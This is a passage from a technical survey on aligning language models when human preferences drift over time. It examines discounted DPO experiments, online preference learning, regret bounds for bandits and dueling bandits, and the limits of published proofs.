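Recent moves now count almost fully and old ones hardly at all. In the example with T = 10,000, this gives 1.6, which is above the true value of 0.49. After conversion to regret, a jump at the last step correctly contributes an amount that does not shrink with T. If the same jump happens at least 810 steps before the end, its contribution is below the published bound. The published rate is therefore right for a learner that has had time to recover from the last large change.

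### The synthetic experiment

Son and colleagues first test the method on simulated log-linear policies. A prompt is a list of four random numbers x_j between 0 and 1, and a response is one of 16 numbered options. Each x_j gives two features, (a + 1)cos(πx_j) and sin(πx_j)/(a + 1), where a is the response's number. The dataset has 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps, and the test uses 100 more comparisons at step 101. The parameter makes its quarter turn between steps 34 and 66. All results are averages over ten runs.

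Ordinary DPO did worst. Non-stationary DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and behaved increasingly like ordinary DPO as γ rose above 0.97. The parameter travels a distance of about 3.14, for which the theoretical formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, within the range that kept accuracy above 80%.

The features make this test unusual. Under the final parameter, the reward is the sum of sin(πx_j) divided by a + 1. The sum is always positive, so the lower-numbered response is better for every prompt. Under the initial parameter, the higher-numbered response is better for half of the prompts. The early preferences are also far stronger. If the numbering starts at 0, the average log-odds are about 6 before the change and 0.5 after it. A fit that retains only a tenth of the old weights still gets log-odds of about 0.6 from them, enough to outweigh many of the current preferences.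 This helps explain why ordinary DPO fails and why accuracy declines once γ is close to 1.

The final preferences are so weak that even perfect predictions would match only about 60% of randomly sampled labels. The reported 80% must therefore be the share of pairs in which the policy identifies the response with the higher true reward.

The experiment provides little evidence about the theorem because the features are so large. The true parameter has length 2, and a ball of this radius allows comparisons with log-odds as high as 60. That makes 1/c about 10²⁶, so the regret bound is uninformative in practice for a dataset of 2,000 comparisons. The last change also ends 34 steps before the end of the data. At γ = 0.9, comparisons from before that point carry less than 3% of the weight. The simulation therefore tests whether the method forgets an old change, and a recency-weighted bound would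 also be small in that case.

### Experiments with a language model

The larger experiments use the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. To save computation, Son and colleagues train a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. They compare non-stationary DPO with ordinary DPO, DPO with the time step written into the prompt, and IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one.

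The experiment on gradual change uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in different countries. The first 33 steps follow answers from the United States, the last 33 follow answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the steps in between use a mixture. The data include only responses whose probabilities differ by at least 0.2 between the two countries, and training uses 10,000 comparisons. The discounted method exceeded 60% accuracy for all three target countries, while the methods that ignore time reached about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because no training prompt was marked with step 101 and the model would have had to extrapolate.

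The second dataset uses prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing. The labels come from one reward model before a switch at step 51, 66 or 81, and from another afterwards. Son and colleagues also vary the share of training pairs on which the two models disagree, from 50% to 100%. The discounted method stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. When the disagreement was large and the switch late, it beat the methods that do not account for time by up to 20 percentage points. At 70% disagreement or less, it did about as well as ordinary DPO.

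The weights of the old and new labels explain much of this pattern. When the reward models disagree on every pair, a fit dominated by old labels learns the reverse of the current preferences.

| First step with new labels | Weight of new labels, ordinary DPO | Weight of new labels, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |
| 91 (not tested) | 10% | 40% |

In every tested case, the new labels have more than half the weight at γ = 0.95. If the switch came at step 88 or later, the old labels would outweigh the new ones, and the discounted method should begin to fail as well. A lower γ would move this point later but increase the noise.

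The third dataset has 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing, with prompts and responses from Helpful-Harmless, which Anthropic published in 2022. The labels follow a helpfulness score at first and a safety score later. The discounted method beat both DPO and IPO after a sudden switch, and its lead was larger when the switch was more recent. In these runs, however, Son and colleagues set γ from the known date of the switch.

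In the gradual version, it beat DPO by more than 10 percentage points. The published formula for this version has the gradual change going in the wrong direction, probably because of a misprint. It switches abruptly to the safety score at step 33, returns gradually to helpfulness by step 66, and then switches abruptly to safety again. If the labels really follow the formula, the experiment tests two sudden changes with a slow reversal between them.

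Son and colleagues also ran the method on UltraFeedback labels that never change, where it matched ordinary DPO. They conclude that discounting does no harm when there is no drift. But at γ = 0.95, discounting makes 100 steps of data only as informative as about 39 equally weighted ones, which raises the noise by a factor of 1.6. This may hardly matter with 10,000 comparisons, but it could with 500. The test is also too small to detect a modest drop in accuracy, since an accuracy near 60% on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

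### What accuracy leaves out

Nearly all of these results are accuracies, meaning the share of test pairs in which the policy's implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. Multiplying every implicit reward by the same positive number does not change these rankings. With a uniform reference policy, accuracy therefore depends on the direction of θ and not on its length, so an estimate far outside Θ would have the same accuracy after being shrunk back to the ball.

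The experiments therefore cannot show how often the estimate leaves Θ or whether projection would help. Son and colleagues describe no projection in the synthetic runs either, and their training loss has no ridge penalty, whereas the theorem is about an estimate that is both penalised and projected.

Accuracy on fixed pairs is also weak evidence of how good the trained model's own responses would be. To measure that, current raters or a current reward model would have to judge new responses.

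The drift in the language-model experiments is also simulated, with all the labels in a dataset changing on the same known schedule. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that research on aligning AI with people's moral judgements often relies on a single session with each person, which can't reveal whether their preferences are stable. It argues for longitudinal data, gathered from the same people over time. Such data would also help separate learning error from tracking error, because repeated answers to one question within a session show how inconsistent a person is, and comparing them with answers given months later shows how much more the answers vary over time.

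No one appears to have published a replication of the experiments. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) lists the method among the many proposed improvements to DPO but does not retest it.

Another line of work does not use dates. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lists changing cultural trends, along with regional and demographic differences, among the reasons why users' preferences may differ from those in the training data. Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst loss over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. This could offer some protection against a change after the last label, if the chosen distance is large enough to include it. In the example with four responses, the safest policy is the uniform reference policy, which has a regret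 of 0.43 whichever way the parameter jumps. Any policy that favours one pair of responses does worse if the jump goes the other way.

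## What changes when the comparisons are collected online?

An online learner refits after every label and can lose reward in every round. A variation budget limits its total loss, though it cannot limit the error of an offline fit at step T. The learner's earlier estimates also influence which comparisons it collects next, whereas much of the offline analysis assumes no such influence.

### Noise that depends on earlier labels

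Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B. A learner collects one vote, and collects a second only if the first is for A. Half the time it stops after a single vote for B, so A's share of the votes is 0. A quarter of the time A gets both votes, and a quarter of the time it gets one of two. A's average share is 37.5%, even though each vote was equally likely to go to A or B.

The sum of the noise does not have this bias. The noise is +0.5 in a vote for A and −0.5 in a vote for B, so the three outcomes give sums of −0.5, 1 and 0, which average zero once weighted by their chances. Such a running sum is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. The noise in the next label averages zero however the learner uses past labels to choose the next comparison. Online proofs therefore bound S_learn with inequalities for martingales. The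 allowance for noise grows only modestly, from about √d to about √(d log t) after t rounds.

Lee and Oh describe a complication caused by discounting. Without discounting, the expected value of the exponential of a suitable noise sum never grows, so a single inequality covers all rounds. With discounting, the sum S becomes γS + Z when a new term Z arrives. If S is negative, multiplying it by γ raises it, so the expected value can grow. Lee and Oh instead prove a separate bound for each round t, with an allowed failure probability that shrinks like 1/t² so that the total over all rounds is at most δ. This adds only a logarithm of t to the squared error bound.

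### Coverage costs reward

An online learner has to produce its own coverage. For deployment, Li and colleagues define the loss in a round as the best response's reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown, because both affect the user's experience. If A is the best response, pairing A with itself adds no loss. But the feature difference is then zero and the label contains no information, so a learner that always paired A with itself could never detect a change in preferences. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), which assumes a fixed reward function, also defines a weaker measure that counts only the better of the two responses. Under that measure, comparing A with B adds no loss as long as one of them is the best response.

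Suppose that both responses count towards the loss, and that A's reward exceeds B's by 1 until this reverses halfway through 10,000 rounds. A learner that always pairs A with itself loses about 5,000. Now suppose it compares A with B in a fraction ε of rounds, and needs about ten such votes to notice the change. The tests lose about 5,000ε in total, and the delay after the change adds about 10/ε. Testing in 4.5% of rounds minimises the total loss, at about 450. With S reversals in T rounds, the same calculation gives a loss proportional to √(ST).

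The learner has to be measured against the best response at each time. *ANACONDA* (2022) makes this point for dueling bandits, online problems in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. If the best option changes halfway, a learner that sticks to one option loses reward in about half of all rounds compared with a benchmark that changes too, but loses almost nothing compared with the best single option.

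Discounted methods with an exploration bonus automatically return to neglected directions. The bonus is proportional to the data-weighted length of an option's feature vector, which grows as old data lose weight. In the one-pair example with γ = 0.954 and λ = 1, this length is 0.21 after a long record of comparisons. If the learner then stops testing the pair, the length rises to 0.57 after 50 rounds and 0.91 after 100. Without discounting, it would stay constant once testing stopped.

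Li and colleagues use two rules for choosing pairs. During training, when only the final model matters, their learner picks the prompt and pair with the largest data-weighted feature difference, which is the most uncertain pair. During deployment, it discards every response that is clearly worse than another, then picks the most uncertain pair among the rest.

Wu and colleagues don't need such a rule. Their learner always compares a response from its current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, so every response the reference policy gives keeps appearing in the data. These comparisons would also provide evidence if preferences changed. But they weight old and new labels equally in their fit, and they assume fixed preferences in their proof.

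### A parameter inside Θ at every round

With γ = 0.954, a constant true value of 2 and W = 3, the one-pair estimate is outside Θ about 6% of the time. An online learner would therefore produce about 60 such estimates on average over 1,000 rounds, and it must correct each one. Projection works, but it requires computing the raw fit first, and an exact fit has to process all the stored comparisons again. Li and colleagues put the total computing time of repeated maximum likelihood at order T² log T.

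They use a one-pass update instead. Let s_t be the gradient of the latest comparison's loss at the current estimate θ_t. Then

θ_(t+1) = the θ in Θ that minimises s_t·θ + ‖θ − θ_t‖²/(2η).

This is a form of mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that can use distances other than the Euclidean one. Here the distance gives more weight to directions in which past comparisons have contributed more curvature, so the estimate moves least where the data are already informative. The learner can discard each comparison after the update. Like the constrained fit, this problem has no false minima, and every estimate lies in Θ by construction. Total computing time is proportional to T.

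Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 6,400 comparisons that it selected from UltraFeedback, using features from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The one-pass method reached 70.4% accuracy in about 1,490 seconds, while repeated maximum likelihood with active selection reached 69.8% in about 4,980 seconds. The one-pass method with random selection reached 69.0%. The accuracies are close, so the clearest gain is in speed.

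This method assumes a fixed parameter. The accumulated curvature grows with every comparison, so the steps shrink roughly as 1/t, and after many rounds the estimate would hardly respond to a change in the parameter. Lee and Oh discount the accumulated curvature, which stops the steps from shrinking. Memory and computing time per round then depend on the number of features but not on t.

Their proof also requires a large λ, which limits the step size in this method. In the one-pair example with W = 2 and γ = 0.954, λ must be at least about 21, roughly four times the discounted curvature of all the votes. The step size then depends more on λ than on γ, and the mean age of the data near θ = 0 is about 35 rounds instead of 22.

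### The step size as a memory

The simplest one-pass method takes plain gradient steps. For one pair, it adds η(o − σ(θ)) to θ after each vote o. Near θ = 0 the logistic slope is 1/4, so each update multiplies the existing error by 1 − η/4, which acts like a discount factor γ. At η = 0.4, γ is 0.9 and one vote moves the estimate by 0.20, the same amount as in the discounted fit.

The discount factor γ that matches a given step size depends on the slope. A step size of 0.184 corresponds to γ = 0.954 near θ = 0, with a mean age of 22 rounds. At θ = 2 the slope is only 0.105, and the mean age rises to about 52 rounds. With a constant step size, old votes therefore lose weight more slowly when the preference is lopsided, whereas with a discount factor all votes lose weight at the same rate.

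The bound that Cutler and colleagues prove on the expected squared error adds up initial error, noise and lag, in that order. Up to constant factors, it is

(1 − μη)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*_0‖² + ηv/μ + (Δ/(μη))².

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the expected loss, v is the variance of the gradient noise and Δ is the typical movement of the target per step. In the one-pair example, μ and v are both 1/4. With Δ = 0.01 and η = 0.184, the lag is 0.22, the same as for the discounted fit. The noise term is 0.184, about twice the actual variance of 0.094. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) sums the three contributions over all rounds for problems with linear updates. It divides the noise term by 2 − ημ, which gives the actual variance of 0.094 here.

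These formulas require μ to be positive, which holds for the logistic loss only on a bounded set. Gradient steps therefore also need the constraint set Θ, and the learner can again shrink θ back into the ball after any step that leaves it. Cutler and colleagues allow such constraints in their analysis. They also show that when drift is small relative to noise, the learner reaches its final accuracy sooner by starting with a large step size and reducing it in stages.

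Many training programs add momentum, which continues part of the previous step to smooth out noise. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, show that momentum can make tracking worse when the target moves, because it also carries forward outdated gradients. Their bound on this penalty grows without limit as the momentum parameter approaches 1. A corresponding lower bound shows that tuning cannot remove the lag when drift dominates noise. In their simulations, which include drifting logistic regression, plain gradient steps tracked the target more reliably.

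### Movement that training causes

Online training updates the estimate and draws new responses from the latest policy. Some developers also replace the reference policy with a more recent one. Neither of these policy updates is a change in human preferences. The tracking sum S_track is zero if raters would still answer every old comparison as they did before, whichever policy wrote the responses.

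Replacing the reference policy can still make the target move. If the reward is w·φ, the optimal policy has parameter θ_ref + w/τ. Suppose a developer starts with θ_ref = 0 and after each round uses that round's optimal policy as the new reference. The target then moves by w/τ every round, although w is constant. If w/τ has length 1 and Θ has radius 3, the target leaves Θ in the fourth round. Discounting the old labels would be the wrong response, because they are still just as valid. The developer knows θ_ref and can avoid the problem by estimating w instead of θ.

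If the reward model is too simple, a change in the responses can look like a change in the raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer a paragraph to a sentence with log-odds of 1, and a paragraph to a full page with log-odds of 0.5. A model with a single feature for length assigns 0 to a sentence, 1 to a paragraph and 2 to a page. While the policy writes sentences and paragraphs, the fitted weight on length is 1. Once it writes paragraphs and pages, the weight is −0.5, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Asking raters about a fixed set of old pairs again would distinguish the two cases, because their answers would stay the same if only the responses had changed.

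Preferences can also change in response to the model. Cutler and colleagues distinguish drift that is independent of the learner from drift that the learner's decisions cause, as when people adapt to a published scoring rule. Their guarantees extend to the second kind if the learner aims for an equilibrium, a decision that is optimal for the population that results from it, though not necessarily the best decision overall. Lee and Oh's bandit proofs exclude such feedback because they assume that the path of θ*_t does not depend on the noise in the labels. This assumption fails if earlier labels change the model's answers and those answers shift users' tastes.

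### Dynamic regret when the parameter drifts

For linear rewards, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu proved that no method can guarantee dynamic regret below order d^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), where P_T is again the distance the parameter moves. Linear models are a special case of generalised linear models, so Wang and colleagues treat the same dependence on T and P_T as the target for both. The table omits d, c and logarithmic factors.

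| Method | Rewards | Available options | Budget | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted fit, Wang and colleagues | linear or generalised linear | fixed, but the proof appears to extend to changing ones | known | P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Discounted mirror descent, Lee and Oh | generalised linear | changing | known | P_T^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| MASTER, Wei and Luo | linear or generalised linear | fixed | unknown | P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
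| *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* | linear | changing | known | P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

MASTER runs a learner designed for fixed preferences alongside tests for change at several time scales, and restarts the learner when a test detects too much change. Its guarantee requires the same options in every round, but a language model receives a new prompt each time, so its options always change. The best option can then differ from round to round even if the parameter stays fixed. Lee and Oh note that the guarantee does not cover changing options, and in their simulations with such options, MASTER's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

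The July 2026 paper on misspecification reductions combines changing options with the better rate. It divides time into blocks of n rounds and restarts at the beginning of each. Within a block, it treats the parameter as fixed at its initial value and counts any drift as an error in the model. If the parameter moves by P within the block and no option's feature vector is longer than L, every predicted reward is wrong by at most LP. Existing methods can tolerate such errors without knowing their size in advance. Leaving out constants, they lose about √n + nP in the block, which over all blocks adds up to

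T/√n + nP_T.

Blocks of order (T/P_T)^(2/3) rounds balance the two terms and give the stated rate. The argument bounds the effect of drift on predicted rewards directly, without converting it into an error in θ. It therefore avoids the amplification from nearly parallel features that weakened the earlier bounds.

The proof allows the available options to depend on earlier rounds, as they do in online preference training, where the current policy generates the responses. However, it requires linear rewards that the learner observes directly, so the result does not yet apply to preference labels.

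### An unknown budget

For three of the four results in the table, setting the discount factor or the block length requires knowing P_T. A common solution when P_T is unknown, called bandit-over-bandit, divides time into blocks and lets a master algorithm choose a discount factor for each. The master scores each choice by the reward earned in that block, and over time it favours the factors that earn more. For a million rounds, about 20 candidate values of 1 − γ, each twice the last, are enough to cover everything from one round of memory to the whole record.

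The master's own learning reduces reward. For linear models with orthogonal features, the sliding-window method of Cheung and colleagues has regret of order P_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) with a known budget, and the master adds a term of order T^(3/4). If we ignore constants, the two terms are about 10,000 and 32,000 for a million rounds and P_T = 1. The added term is larger until P_T exceeds about 32.

Preference labels make this harder because they record which response won but not how much reward either received. A low win rate for one response may mean that the other improved. The master would need another measure of reward, such as direct comparisons between responses from learners with different discount factors.

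### Pairwise labels, online data and drift together

Proofs exist for all three together when the learner chooses among K separate options. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove regret of order √(SKT) for S changes and V_T^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for gradual variation V_T, up to logarithms. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do better in general. But these learners do not use features, so they cannot use a result for one option to learn about similar ones. If K is as large as T, the first bound exceeds T and is useless. A language model has far more possible responses than that.

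*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous decisions, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. The learner compares two points, each a small distance δ from its current decision, one in a random direction and the other in the opposite direction. It then treats the winning direction as a rough estimate of the way to improve. Its regret is of order T^(3/4)√(1 + P_T/D), where D is the diameter of the set of possible decisions and P_T is the distance the best decision moves.

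The curvature constant c does not appear in this analysis, because two nearby decisions are almost equally good, which keeps the logistic slope close to its maximum. But each label therefore contains little information. With δ = 0.1 and losses that change at a rate of at most 1, the better point wins at most 55% of the time. In ten dimensions, each gradient estimate has length 100, while the true gradient has length at most 1.

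The learner also doesn't need to know P_T, because it can run several copies with different step sizes and update them all from the same label. But Lu and colleagues optimise a decision and do not estimate θ*_t, so their result bounds neither learning error nor tracking error. The result also requires losses that are convex in the decision.

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies online DPO. Automatic checkers score each response on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the learner uses the user's past choices to infer a set of possible trade-offs between these qualities. It discards responses that lose under every inferred trade-off, then asks the user to compare the pair whose ranking varies most across the trade-offs. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of queries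 that include a clearly inferior response grows only like the square of log T.

The responses come from the current policy, but the reference policy and the parameter behind the scores are fixed, and the theorem does not cover preference drift. To remove noise, the learner ignores a choice that strongly contradicts every trade-off it has inferred so far. This could make drift harder to track, because a user whose taste has really reversed would make such choices.

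*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) allows preferences to change. The agent stores each user's preferences in a written memory, asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous and revises the memory when the user corrects a mistake. If preferences change K times and no instruction is ambiguous, the agent makes at most about K mistakes, because the first correction after each change updates the memory. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. Each correction reveals the right action without noise, so the analysis includes tracking error but almost no learning error, and it does not apply to noisy pairwise labels.

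*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) combines individual preferences with drift, but only the context drifts. Average rewards and each user's preferences stay fixed, and the drift affects only how noisy the rewards are.

For a drifting θ*_t with features, the closest result is the error bound of Lee and Oh. It applies to any rule that chooses the next vector from past data, so the vector can be a feature difference and the reward a preference label. In a data-weighted norm, the distance from θ_t to θ*_t is then at most a noise term plus a constant times

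Σ_p γ^((t − 1 − p)/2) √((1 − γ^p)/(1 − γ)) ‖θ*_(p+1) − θ*_p‖.

Recent drift counts almost fully and older drift counts progressively less, as in the corrected bound for offline DPO. The estimate is in Θ at every round. This gives a proved error bound for online pairwise labels under drift, although Lee and Oh do not discuss comparisons.

Their regret theorem does not carry over in the same way, because it does not measure the quality of both responses. Li and colleagues' regret bound for deployment does measure both, but their rule for discarding responses uses an error bound that assumes no drift, so after a change it could discard the response that has just become the best. None of these papers proves a regret bound that counts the reward of both responses in a setting with features, pairwise labels and a drifting parameter.
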